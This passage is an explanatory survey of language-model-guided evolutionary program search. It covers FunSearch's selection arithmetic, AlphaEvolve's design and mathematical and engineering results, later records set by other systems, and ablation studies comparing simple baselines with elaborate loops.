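Keeping the one correct sample in 100 amounts to about 6.6 bits of selection (log₂ 100). Each round starts from the previous round's winner, so the bits add up to about 66 over ten rounds. A single round of best-of-n selection with the same thousand samples provides at most 8.5 bits. The ten-round loop reaches a program that the proposer would have produced from the original prompt only once in 10²⁰ tries.

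No individual step in this model is impressive. Romera-Paredes and colleagues similarly say that the real proposer's suggestions "marginally improve" on existing programs, and that the evolutionary algorithm turns them into discoveries.

The saving depends on partial credit. If the score stays at zero until all ten edits are in place, the evaluator can't distinguish a program with one correct edit from the 99 spoiled ones. The system then has to pick a program to build on at random and pick correctly ten times in a row, so the search is back to about 10²⁰ samples. If the score instead rises after every second edit, a sample has to make two correct edits at once, which happens once in 10,000 samples, so making all ten edits takes about 50,000 samples.

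The proposer also has to preserve earlier gains. FunSearch's proposer rewrites the whole function each time, using earlier versions only as examples, so it can easily drop something that worked. Suppose each earlier edit survives a rewrite with probability r. When j edits are in place, a sample improves the program only if it keeps all of them and adds the next one, which has probability rʲ/100. A failure wastes only one sample, because the old program is still in the database. But if r is low, the later edits take a very long time to find. At r = 1/100, the proposer is no more likely to keep an edit than to find it again, so feeding programs back achieves almost nothing.

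| When the score rises | Chance that an earlier edit survives | Average number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| After every edit | 100% | 1,000 |
| After every second edit | 100% | 50,000 |
| After every fifth edit | 100% | 20 billion |
| Only after all ten | 100% | 10²⁰ |
| After every edit | 90% | 1,700 |
| After every edit | 50% | 102,000 |
| After every edit | 1% | 10²⁰ |

Cap sets suit this kind of search because every additional vector raises the score by one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best with such "rich" feedback rather than a pass/fail verdict. They give theorem proving as an example of a task outside its scope, since it is unclear how to score a proof that is only partly right. By contrast, if the task is to satisfy as many logical conditions as possible, the number satisfied can serve as the score.

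In real searches, later improvements tend to be harder than early ones. Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, gives figures for FunSearch's best run on an admissible set of 3,003 vectors. The starting function fell 1,161 vectors short of the complete set. The gap was 468 vectors after 840 calls to the language model and 75 after 88,548 calls. The run reached the complete set after 1,732,100 calls, so about 95% of the calls went into the last 75 vectors. This fits the sum above if a few of the probabilities are much smaller than the rest, because the rarest steps then account for nearly all of the samples.

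Two of five runs found this complete set. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed the feedback and drew every program from the initial prompt, none of five runs found it.

### How much people supplied

In *FunSearch*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, Alhussein Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) said it had made the first discovery on challenging open problems in science or mathematics using language models, and they planned to extend it to "society's pressing scientific and engineering challenges". Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, considered the excitement unwarranted. He saw essentially no reason to expect a method that works on such a limited class of mathematical problems to help with society's challenges.

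Davis's main criticism was that the language model played a very small part in the discovery. FunSearch is a form of genetic programming, an older technique that makes many small changes to programs and keeps the variants that do best. The model only supplies the changes, receiving two functions and writing a third, millions of times, without being told what problem it is working on. Davis imagines replacing the model with an AI that has superhuman mathematical ability. That AI might be able to work out the capacity of cap sets and prove the answer, but nobody would ever ask it to.

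This is slightly overstated. In the published cap set code, the function that FunSearch evolves has a one-line description that mentions the cap set, which gives the model some hint of the topic. But the system leaves the greedy algorithm out of the prompt, so the prompt doesn't show how the skeleton will use the function.

People also supplied the skeleton, the evaluator and the starting function. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that a skeleton leaves FunSearch with "precisely the part that is usually the hardest to come up with". It also saves the model from rewriting familiar code, where any mistake could ruin the whole program. Davis agrees that the model should not write the skeleton but finds this explanation misleading. Davis thinks that inventing a good skeleton is harder than inventing a good priority function, and that people have to do it because the model would probably fail.

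The experiments in the supplement support Davis on how much the skeleton matters. When the proposer had to write code that output the whole ordered list of vectors, instead of a priority for each one, none of five runs found the set of 3,003. Omar Fawzi also calls the choice of a good skeleton "crucial" in his slides. In another test, the researchers kept the skeleton and the loop but replaced the language model with random changes from a hand-made list. After more than 50 million programs, these runs were still at least 240 vectors short, which was much worse than with the language model but better than the researchers had expected. The model clearly helped, but the search could make considerable progress with only the parts that people designed.

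Davis was also surprised that the skeleton was so simple, and suggested priority functions that depend on which vectors are already in the set. The researchers had tried this for cap sets, but it hadn't improved the results.

They also disagree about why short programs matter. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that FunSearch succeeds partly because it looks, loosely speaking, for solutions with low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning ones that a very short program can generate. Davis objects that a program of about 40 lines could find the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every possibility, given unlimited time, so a search for the shortest program would end with a useless one. This is a fair objection to the term, but the researchers' practical point still holds. FunSearch discards programs that run too long, and among the fast ones, a short program can still describe a set far too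 large to search for vector by vector.

Davis considers the discovery of the symmetry in the admissible sets the most interesting part of the project. Davis gives "99.99% of the credit" for it to Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team and a leading expert on cap sets, but notes that the discovery was possible only because FunSearch produces code that people can read.

The paper's claims are more modest than the publicity. It describes the language model as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas" that probably makes little use of the problem's context, which is close to Davis's description. Davis also thought FunSearch was one of the most niche and least promising ways of applying AI to mathematics, and that forecast has held up less well. According to Omar Fawzi, by June 2026 people were using the approach very widely, and its successor AlphaEvolve had helped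 with hundreds of mathematical problems.

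## Language models that write search programs: AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, edits whole program files that can be hundreds of lines long, whereas FunSearch evolves one function of ten or twenty lines. AlphaEvolve usually needs only thousands of samples, compared with about a million for FunSearch. It can also spend hours scoring a candidate and spread the work over many machines, while FunSearch has to score each function within about 20 minutes on one processor. For most mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve's candidates are search programs, which look for a good construction when they run.

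### One cycle of the loop

The user supplies an evaluator and a complete starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that the proposer may change. The system then repeats a cycle. It draws a *parent* program from its database, along with several other past programs as inspiration. It builds a prompt from their code and scores, plus instructions and any background the user adds, such as equations or whole papers. The proposer returns one or more edits to the parent. The evaluator runs and scores the edited program, and the system stores the program and its scores in the database, where later cycles can draw on them.

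Each edit contains a passage from the parent program and the text that should replace it. The rest of the program stays the same, so unlike in FunSearch, good code survives unless an edit changes it, which matters in a program of several hundred lines. Users can still ask for complete rewrites of short programs.

Novikov and colleagues used two language models as proposers, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the slower but more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro. Flash produces many candidates quickly, and Pro occasionally contributes a better idea that later programs can build on. The system also varies the prompts by picking at random among wordings the user has written. The models can also write instructions for future prompts. These instructions evolve in a separate database.

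Evaluating one candidate can take around 100 hours of computing time, so AlphaEvolve can test candidates in stages and drop those that do badly on an early, easy test. If the easy test takes one minute, the full test takes ten hours, and 95% of candidates fail the easy one, then testing a thousand candidates takes about 517 hours of computing instead of 10,000. However, the system may drop a program that does badly on the easy test but would have done well on the full one.

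If the database supplied only the highest-scoring programs, the prompts would soon all look alike. AlphaEvolve therefore keeps separate islands of programs, as FunSearch did, and combines them with ideas from MAP-Elites, an older algorithm that sorts candidates into categories by their characteristics and keeps the best in each. If length were one of the characteristics, a short program with a middling score could survive as the best of the short ones. Users can also define several scores, which Novikov and colleagues found often improves results even when users care about only one of them, perhaps because programs that excel in different ways give the language model more varied examples.

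### Search mode

A call to a large language model is slow, while a computer can often check a mathematical construction in a tiny fraction of a second. Georgiev and colleagues ran into this imbalance on the first problem they tried, which was to find a function that keeps a large overlap with every slightly shifted copy of itself. They asked the model for the function directly, so each call produced only one candidate. They then had the evaluator also score thousands of variations on each suggested function. This worked badly, partly because people had fixed the kinds of variation in advance, and partly because some functions exploited the evaluator's numerical integration. Next, they tried having the model write the search program itself.

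In *search mode*, the evaluator starts a candidate program and gives it the best construction that any earlier program has found. The program then has a fixed time, such as 100 or 1,000 seconds, to look for a better one. Its score is the score of the best construction it finds.

If a program can change and check a construction 10,000 times a second, it tries ten million constructions in 1,000 seconds, all from one call to the language model. A run with 5,000 such programs tries 50 billion constructions.

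Much of the optimization therefore takes place inside the programs. By the formula for best-of-n selection, keeping the best of 5,000 programs in a single round applies at most 10.8 bits of selection among programs. A program that drew ten million constructions at random and kept the best would apply up to 21.8 bits of selection among constructions. Real search programs usually optimize much more than that, because they improve a construction step by step, as an evolutionary loop does.

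Each program starts from the best construction found so far, so the kind of program that scores well changes during a run. Early on, high-scoring programs make big improvements to a poor construction, while later ones make tiny corrections to a nearly perfect one. A series of specialized programs often produces the final construction, and the last of them might achieve little from a random start. The programs can also be hard to interpret, although mathematicians can still study the construction they found.

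One problem is to find a non-negative function whose convolution with itself is as close as possible to a flat-topped block. A score of at most 1 measures the resemblance, and the record was 0.8892. AlphaEvolve reached 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Boyer and Li then independently reached 0.9016 with gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust all of a function's values in the direction that most improves the score. Georgiev and colleagues responded by running AlphaEvolve for longer. Within a few hours the evolved programs were also using gradient methods, and they eventually reached 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps. A language model can write a program that finds 50,000 suitable numbers, even though it would have no realistic chance of producing them directly.

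Search mode suits irregular objects like this one. For highly symmetric objects, Novikov and colleagues suspect it is better to evolve programs that build the object directly, as FunSearch did, because such programs can be short. Georgiev and colleagues also used a *generalizer mode*, in which one program has to handle every size of a problem and is scored on its average over many sizes. This is harder, but it can produce a general formula, as it did for some new finite-field Kakeya sets.

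### Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices

The usual way of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks, and again for each product of two blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

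The same trick works on larger matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can be divided into 4 × 4 grids of blocks at six successive levels, and using 48 multiplications instead of 49 at every level reduces the total by about 12%. Some earlier methods used fewer than 49 multiplications but don't work on blocks. AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system, had found a 47-multiplication method that does, but only for arithmetic modulo 2.

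All methods that work on blocks have the same form. Each multiplication takes a weighted sum of the 16 entries of the first matrix and multiplies it by a weighted sum of the 16 entries of the second. Each of the 16 entries of the answer is then a weighted sum of these products. With 48 multiplications there are 48 × (16 + 16 + 16) = 2,304 weights to choose. The method is correct if they satisfy

∑ᵣ uᵣᵢ vᵣⱼ wᵣₖ = tᵢⱼₖ

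for all i, j and k from 1 to 16, which makes 4,096 equations. The sum runs over the 48 multiplications, and u, v and w are the weights for the first matrix, the second matrix and the answer. The number tᵢⱼₖ is 1 if entry i of the first matrix times entry j of the second belongs in entry k of the answer, and 0 otherwise.

AlphaEvolve started from a program that used a standard gradient method. The program chose random weights, measured the total squared error in the equations, and adjusted all the weights a little at a time to reduce it. Such methods often get stuck. In *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026), none of 400 gradient-based runs from random starts found a solution with 48 multiplications, even though one exists.

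The evaluator ran each evolved program on several matrix sizes, with several random starts for each. It scored the program on the lowest number of multiplications achieved and on the share of starts that achieved it. The second score gives credit for partial progress, such as reaching 49 multiplications in 30% of starts instead of 10%, even if the lowest number is still 49. To make sure solutions were exact, the evaluator rounded every weight to the nearest whole or half number before checking the solution.

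Novikov and colleagues published the changes that accumulated in one program over 15 mutations. The evolved program adds random noise to the weights and the target, and sometimes replaces a few weights with random numbers, which helps the search escape dead ends. A new penalty leads the search towards exact solutions by growing with a weight's distance from the nearest whole or half number. Its influence starts at zero and rises during the run, so the search can range widely at first and settle on simple values later. The program also starts from smaller weights, discourages very large ones and uses AdamW, a variant of its original optimizer that keeps shrinking the weights slightly. It has thirteen adjustable settings, up from two in the original.

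Most of these are familiar techniques from training neural networks, but nobody had found a combination of them that reached 48. People also gave a hint by asking in the prompt for programs that produce weights close to whole numbers.

According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 14 of the 54 matrix sizes tested, matched it for 38, and fell short for two. Multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 6 matrix, for example, now takes 90 multiplications instead of 93.

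AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method needs complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas and Pernet, June 2025) removed this drawback with a transformation that turns all the weights into rational numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 204 additions and other fast operations besides the 48 multiplications. The minimum number of multiplications could be much lower than 48, because mathematicians have proved only that any such method needs at least 34.

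For very large matrices, the work grows as a power of the matrix's size, and theorists care about the exponent. It is about 2.807 for Strassen's method and 2.792 for the new one. Far more complicated methods, which nobody uses in practice, have much lower exponents. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* lowered the best known exponent to 2.371177. AlphaEvolve again contributed a better search method, by helping to design the optimization algorithm behind this result.

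### Success rates and failures

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. These rates don't carry over to open problems in general, because each problem had to involve a construction that a program could score, and most of the improvements were on problems that the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao had suggested and helped to formulate. In many of the ties, the known construction is probably already the best possible.

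The improvements also varied a lot in size. Erdős's minimum overlap problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no single difference between the groups occurs too often. AlphaEvolve lowered the best known value from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

Georgiev and colleagues, including Gómez-Serrano and Tao, later tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and also reported the failures. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several.

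AlphaEvolve needed substantial help on some problems. One involves *difference bases*, sets of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} is a difference base for n = 6. The aim is to make the square of the set's size, divided by n, as small as possible. The record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers with n = 6,166, and AlphaEvolve couldn't beat it by itself. After the researchers supplied code for a classical construction called Singer difference sets, AlphaEvolve reached 2.6390.

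Another problem is to overlap n thin triangles with different slants so that together they cover as little area as possible. In search mode, AlphaEvolve beat a known construction by Keich for particular values of n after five to ten steps of evolution, which took an hour or two. In generalizer mode, its first programs did worse than Keich's construction when n was large. Its programs became competitive only when the prompt suggested that construction as a starting point.

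Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but getting the evaluator right can take several attempts. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, applied AlphaEvolve to three open conjectures, with about ten experiments for each. A typical run lasted 15 to 24 hours and produced more than 5,000 candidates. Between runs, Bérczi revised the tests and the scoring. For example, a method for reconstructing a network shouldn't depend on how its points are numbered, so the evaluator renumbered them at random several times and used the worst or nearly the worst score. On another conjecture, complete successes were so rare that Bérczi changed the scoring to give credit for partial ones. These searches produced algorithms and new conjectures, but no proofs.

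### Records that have since fallen

The *kissing number* in a given dimension is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 for circles in the plane and 12 for ordinary spheres. In 11 dimensions the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. The score was the total overlap between spheres, so a program could reduce it gradually towards zero. A total below about 10⁻²⁰ was small enough to prove that an exact arrangement existed nearby. No arrangement can have more than 868 spheres, so arrangements larger than 593 may still exist.

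The record of 593 lasted less than a year. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents from different owners work on open problems. The agents can see each other's best solutions and discuss them. One agent took another's nearly valid arrangement of 594 spheres and reduced the remaining error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. It then found that certain products of the coordinates were almost exactly whole numbers, and made them exact to get a valid arrangement. Bianchi and colleagues' agents extended this to 600 spheres, found that all the new arrangements shared a core of 496 spheres, and used that structure to reach 604.

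EinsteinArena opened in March 2026, and by May its agents had set 11 records, nine of which beat records held by AlphaEvolve. Several of the improvements were very small.

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 604 (EinsteinArena) |
| Self-convolution close to a flat block | higher | 0.9610 | 0.9626 (EinsteinArena) |
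| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | lower | 0.380924 | 0.380868 (SimpleTES) |
| 50 points spread out on a sphere | higher | 0.5134719 | 0.5134721 (EinsteinArena) |
| 16 points, largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.889266 | 12.889230 (EinsteinArena) |

In May, the site still listed AlphaEvolve as the record holder for difference bases. On the minimum overlap problem, three other AI systems had improved on its result in succession: TTT-Discover, the EinsteinArena agents and SimpleTES.

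*Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) reported kissing-number records in nineteen other dimensions, with improvements ranging from one extra sphere in dimension 25 to 8,736 in dimension 43. Its multi-agent system, Qiushi Engine, improved a score within a fixed description of the problem, tried different mathematical descriptions, and worked out proofs for what it found.

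### Cheap successors

Searches of this kind no longer need a large laboratory. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* describes a system of about 400 lines of code that ran overnight on an ordinary PC. It used the language model Claude Fable 5.1, which cost $27.72, and set ten records for packing between 101 and 114 circles into a square. The new packings beat the old records by 2.4% to 5.4%.

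The language model contributed little to these records, because the simple starting program beat all ten old ones before the model had proposed anything. The fourteen rounds that followed raised the total score over twelve packing problems by only about 1%, from 59.39 to 59.98. Nearly all of that gain came in the first five rounds, which cost $4.96. The system set no records for 26 and 32 circles, sizes on which other people and AI systems had already worked hard, so the old records for larger numbers of circles were probably just weak.

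Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used the open-source system OpenEvolve to fit as many ones as possible into grids of zeros and ones. The nine cells where any three rows cross any three columns must never all be ones. For three grid sizes, the search found grids that reached an upper limit mathematicians had already proved, which settled the exact maximum. A grid with 11 rows and 21 columns, for example, can hold at most 116 ones. Each size cost $15 to $30, and each batch of 100 rounds took about ten minutes.

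For 41 other sizes, the search produced the first published lower bounds. On seven sizes with known answers, it found the best possible grid for four and missed it for three, so some of the 41 new bounds can probably go higher.

### Engineering at Google and a commercial service

Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own systems since before the public announcement. One early use was Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine can run out of memory while much of its processor is idle, or the other way round, and then no further job fits. Borg gives each suitable machine a score and prefers those with high scores. AlphaEvolve's scoring rule is

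−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. A job that would take half of each gets −3. A job that would take 90% of the free processor capacity and 10% of the free memory gets about −10.1, because it would leave memory that few later jobs could use. The last two terms make the rule favor balance.

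Novikov and colleagues tested the rule in a simulator, using records of past workloads, and then on recent workloads that the search hadn't seen. After Google introduced it everywhere, the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise have been stranded. The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad score can waste capacity but can't put a job on an unsuitable machine.

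AlphaEvolve also sped up a *kernel*, a low-level routine, that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini. The routine splits large matrices into tiles, and AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the tile sizes. The search used half of a collection of real matrix shapes, and the researchers tested the result on the other half. The kernel became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Gemini therefore helped speed up its own training, although Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and say each turn of this feedback loop takes months.

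AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, but the company's other design tools independently found the same bits. A year later, Novikov and colleagues reported that Google was using the system regularly in chip design. They also described a change to the Spanner database that cut the extra data written to storage by 20%.

Google Cloud opened a private preview of AlphaEvolve in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*). *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that the service has been generally available since July 9, 2026. Customers provide a starting program and an evaluator, and they can run the evaluator on their own machines. The service sends them candidate programs, and they send back the scores.

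The runs are small compared with FunSearch's. The payments company Klarna tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks and doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Coolblue, an online retailer, reduced the error in its demand forecasts by more than 5% in only about 200 rounds. Its evaluator combined accuracy over the first seven days with accuracy over the full 28, and heavily penalized forecasts that were too low because they could leave the company short of stock.

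## How much iteration and model strength each contribute

An evolutionary loop can in principle enormously reduce the number of samples a search needs, but the results of real searches may have other causes. A strong language model may write a good enough program on its first attempt, or people may set up a problem so well that almost any method solves it. To find out what produced the results, researchers have removed parts of these systems, run much simpler methods on the same problems, and examined the records of individual runs.

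### AlphaEvolve with parts removed

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations of AlphaEvolve, removing one component at a time. In the version without evolution, every prompt contained the original starting program, even after the system had found better ones. This worsened the results on both problems they tested, matrix multiplication and kissing numbers, as did leaving background information out of the prompts. On matrix multiplication, the results also got worse when they used only a small language model, and when they let the proposer rewrite only the function that measures the error instead of the whole program.

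This is good evidence that AlphaEvolve needs to build on earlier programs, at least on these two problems. But the experiment compared the complete loop to a version with no feedback, so a much simpler way of reusing programs might have done as well.

### Two simple baselines

Gideoni and colleagues tested simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they compared these methods with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models and used the same bare prompts.

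One baseline was independent sampling, which drew up to 2,000 programs from the same prompt and kept the best. The other was a simple sequential method, which drew 20 programs, picked three at random from those that had run without errors, and put these three into the prompt for the next 20. It started again from nothing after ten generations and drew up to 1,200 programs in all. Scores didn't affect which programs were picked, but they were included in the prompt, so the prompt still indicated which of the three had done best.

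Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the sequential method did so on six. The table also gives AlphaEvolve's results from May 2025.

| Problem | Better if | Independent sampling | Sequential method | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| 16 points, largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
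| 11 points that form no small triangle | higher | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Packing 26 circles | higher | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | lower | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |
| Peak of a self-convolution | lower | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.522 | 1.505 |
| Self-convolution close to a flat block | higher | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Sets with many differences and few sums | higher | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
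| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |

ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so another run could change some of these comparisons. Still, if its extra components made a large difference, it should have won more often.

The ties are easiest to understand for the small problems. The uncertainty inequality has three numbers to choose, and the 16-point problem has 32. Each program could run for up to five minutes, so a single sample that used a good numerical optimizer could reach the best known value, leaving nothing for a loop to improve.

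AlphaEvolve's kissing arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions has 6,523 coordinates. Mathematicians already had an arrangement of 592, but the simple methods fell far short. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more information about the problem. But ShinkaEvolve, which also uses an evolutionary loop, reached only 402, so the loop was clearly not enough on the smaller budget.

Feedback mattered more in machine-learning competitions, where first attempts almost never run without errors. Gideoni and colleagues had to let the model repair its own code in both baselines. Even with these repairs, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for such contests, in only two of ten competitions, while the sequential method did so in six.

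### How people pose the problem

Changing the problem's formulation made more difference than changing the search method. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Both must be zero or negative at the origin, and each must be zero or positive beyond some distance from it. The aim is to minimize the product of these two distances.

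AlphaEvolve's formulation defined the function as a combination of four standard curves, and with it all the methods lowered an earlier value of 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight curves and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget. Changing the formulation lowered the value about twenty times as much as searching within the old one had.

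The value 0.3482 was not a record. Georgiev and colleagues had already reached 0.3216 with AlphaEvolve by using a different family of curves, and mathematicians had announced 0.3102 without AlphaEvolve.

Restricting a problem has the opposite effect. When Gideoni and colleagues capped the radius of each circle in the packing problem at 0.1, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all stopped at 2.514. The largest radius in the best unrestricted packings is about 0.13.

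Advice in the prompt can matter as much as the formulation. Georgiev and colleagues give an example with Nikodym sets. In a plane of q × q points, a Nikodym set contains, for every point of the plane, all the other points on some line through it. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. When q is the square of a prime, known constructions leave out about q^1.5 points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only around q log q points, which is far fewer when q is large. After the researchers told it that a set of the better size existed, without explaining how to build one, it immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^1.5 points, and it eventually matched the known size.

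However, advice that helps one system can hurt another. ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing prompt lowered independent sampling's score from 2.632 to 2.626 and the sequential method's from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's designers wrote the prompt's hints to prevent mistakes that their own system tended to make.

### What happens during a run

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined the complete records of 121 runs of 100 rounds each. The runs used four evolutionary systems, including ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, and five language models on six mathematical and ten programming-contest problems.

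The chain of parents from the final best program back to the starting program had a median length of six steps for mathematics and four for the contests. Most of the 100 rounds therefore produced programs that were not ancestors of the best program.

The systems also restored lines they had deleted. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines an edit added were exact copies of lines an earlier edit in the same chain had deleted, usually about five rounds before. This share grew over the course of the run in 118 of the 121 runs.

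The most common edits changed numerical settings, such as a step size or the number of repetitions. Edits that changed the algorithm's structure or made it more efficient were rarer but more likely to raise the score.

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much of a gain depended on luck. They took 36 moments at which a run had found a new best program and gave a language model the prompt from each one ten more times. The replays almost never produced the same program, but they recovered a median of 0.76 of the original score. Much of the gain could therefore be reproduced from the prompt, which already contained the results of earlier rounds.

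In another experiment, they took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only their numerical settings. They used Bayesian optimization, a standard method that chooses which values to try next based on the results so far. After 24 evaluations, the tuned program matched or beat the run's final best program in 13 of 15 cases. In one case, the run ended with a score of 0.521, while tuning a program from the middle of it gave 0.886. This suggests that the later rounds of these runs were mostly an inefficient way to tune numerical settings.

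### Keeping only the best program

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) greatly simplified the loop in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*. Their method, Hill Sampling, draws a batch of edits to the best program found so far. If an edited program scores at least as well, the next batch starts from it. The method keeps no other programs and does nothing to maintain diversity.

With the same number of samples, Hill Sampling was clearly better at packing 26 circles than independent sampling of edits to the starting program, and it also found the best solution to Erdős's minimum overlap problem. Its best packing scored 2.635983085, which beat the best previously published value by less than a hundred-millionth, and took 14 batches of 512 edits and less than five hours on eight graphics processors. On the overlap problem it reached 0.380898, against AlphaEvolve's 0.380923.

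On the overlap problem, Beck and colleagues also tried adding back many features of larger systems, but none helped. They kept several good programs instead of one, chose programs that differed from one another, ran separate populations, and showed the proposer the output of its code. This is strong evidence that simple feedback is enough for that problem, though the study covered only three problems and used a different language model for each.

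On the third problem, which asks for a set of whole numbers with many differences and few sums, every method's best score was about 96% of AlphaEvolve's. The starting program searched for numbers below 250, while the best known sets can range into the millions. As with the uncertainty inequality, people had set up the search in a way that excluded the better answers. Beck and colleagues tried again with a different model, no starting program and a hint about the range, and reached 99%.

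Other work also supports simple loops. Smith built an agent that had to write down a prediction for every edit and then fill in a worksheet comparing it with the result. The agent did no better than a minimal loop in Smith's tests. The main counter-evidence is *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes a more elaborate system that beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. Based on ablations, the paper attributes this success to the components working together.

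### Why these findings are compatible

Most of these results are consistent if the effect of having feedback is separated from the effect of the loop's design. AlphaEvolve's ablation and the Hill Sampling experiments both compare some feedback with none, and feedback helps in both. In most comparisons among different kinds of loop, a simple one is enough.

The problems also differ in how much room they leave for improvement. If one sample in a thousand reaches the best value that a formulation allows, independent sampling finds it for a few dollars and no feedback loop can find a better one. Feedback can only improve on independent sampling when good programs are rare among the proposer's first attempts but reachable through intermediate programs with rising scores.

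Even short chains of parents can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a run of 100 samples consists of six necessary steps, each taking about 17 samples. Independent sampling would have to get all six right at once, which would take about 17⁶, or 24 million, samples. This example gives an upper limit on the reduction, because real programs can often skip steps or reach the same score by another route. Independent sampling succeeded on several of the nine problems, which suggests that this happens often.

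The tuning experiment isn't evidence against early feedback either, because it started from programs that the loop had already improved. It showed that a method using less compute could replace the loop from that point on.

Generating more ideas can't help much if the model doesn't propose good ones. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), 100 rounds of ordinary program evolution raised the score on one task from 0.791 to only 0.797. Researching ideas before writing code, along with better debugging, led to clear improvements.

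### Stronger and weaker proposers

Novikov and colleagues report that FunSearch gained nothing from larger language models, while AlphaEvolve did better with stronger ones. This is probably partly because AlphaEvolve's prompts are much fuller, which gives a larger model more chances to use what it learned in training.

Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with a cheap one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. On a fairly easy problem, about the peak of a self-convolution, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so it still cost much less. Many runs with the cheapest model beat the previous record for a few dollars in total. However, the evaluator has to run the program that each call produces. If each evaluation takes many hours of computing, doubling the number of calls can cost more than using the expensive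 model.

On Nikodym sets, a harder problem, the cheap model failed to find the most elaborate constructions, and being able to afford more calls doesn't help if the model never generates the necessary idea.

The ten-edit model of FunSearch's loop helps explain both results. In that example, each edit had a 1-in-100 chance, and the loop needed about 1,000 samples. A weaker model with half the chance of making each edit needs about 2,000. With independent sampling, the same weakness would multiply the number of samples by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A loop therefore needs relatively few extra samples to make up for a uniformly weaker model. But if the weaker model makes one of the edits only once in ten million tries, that edit alone takes about ten million samples.

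Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only high-end models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheaper, weaker models. They suggest that the weaker models help because they tend to propose different approaches.

### Training the proposer during the search

All the loops described so far change only the proposer's prompts and leave its weights fixed. Some newer systems also train the proposer on the problem while they search.

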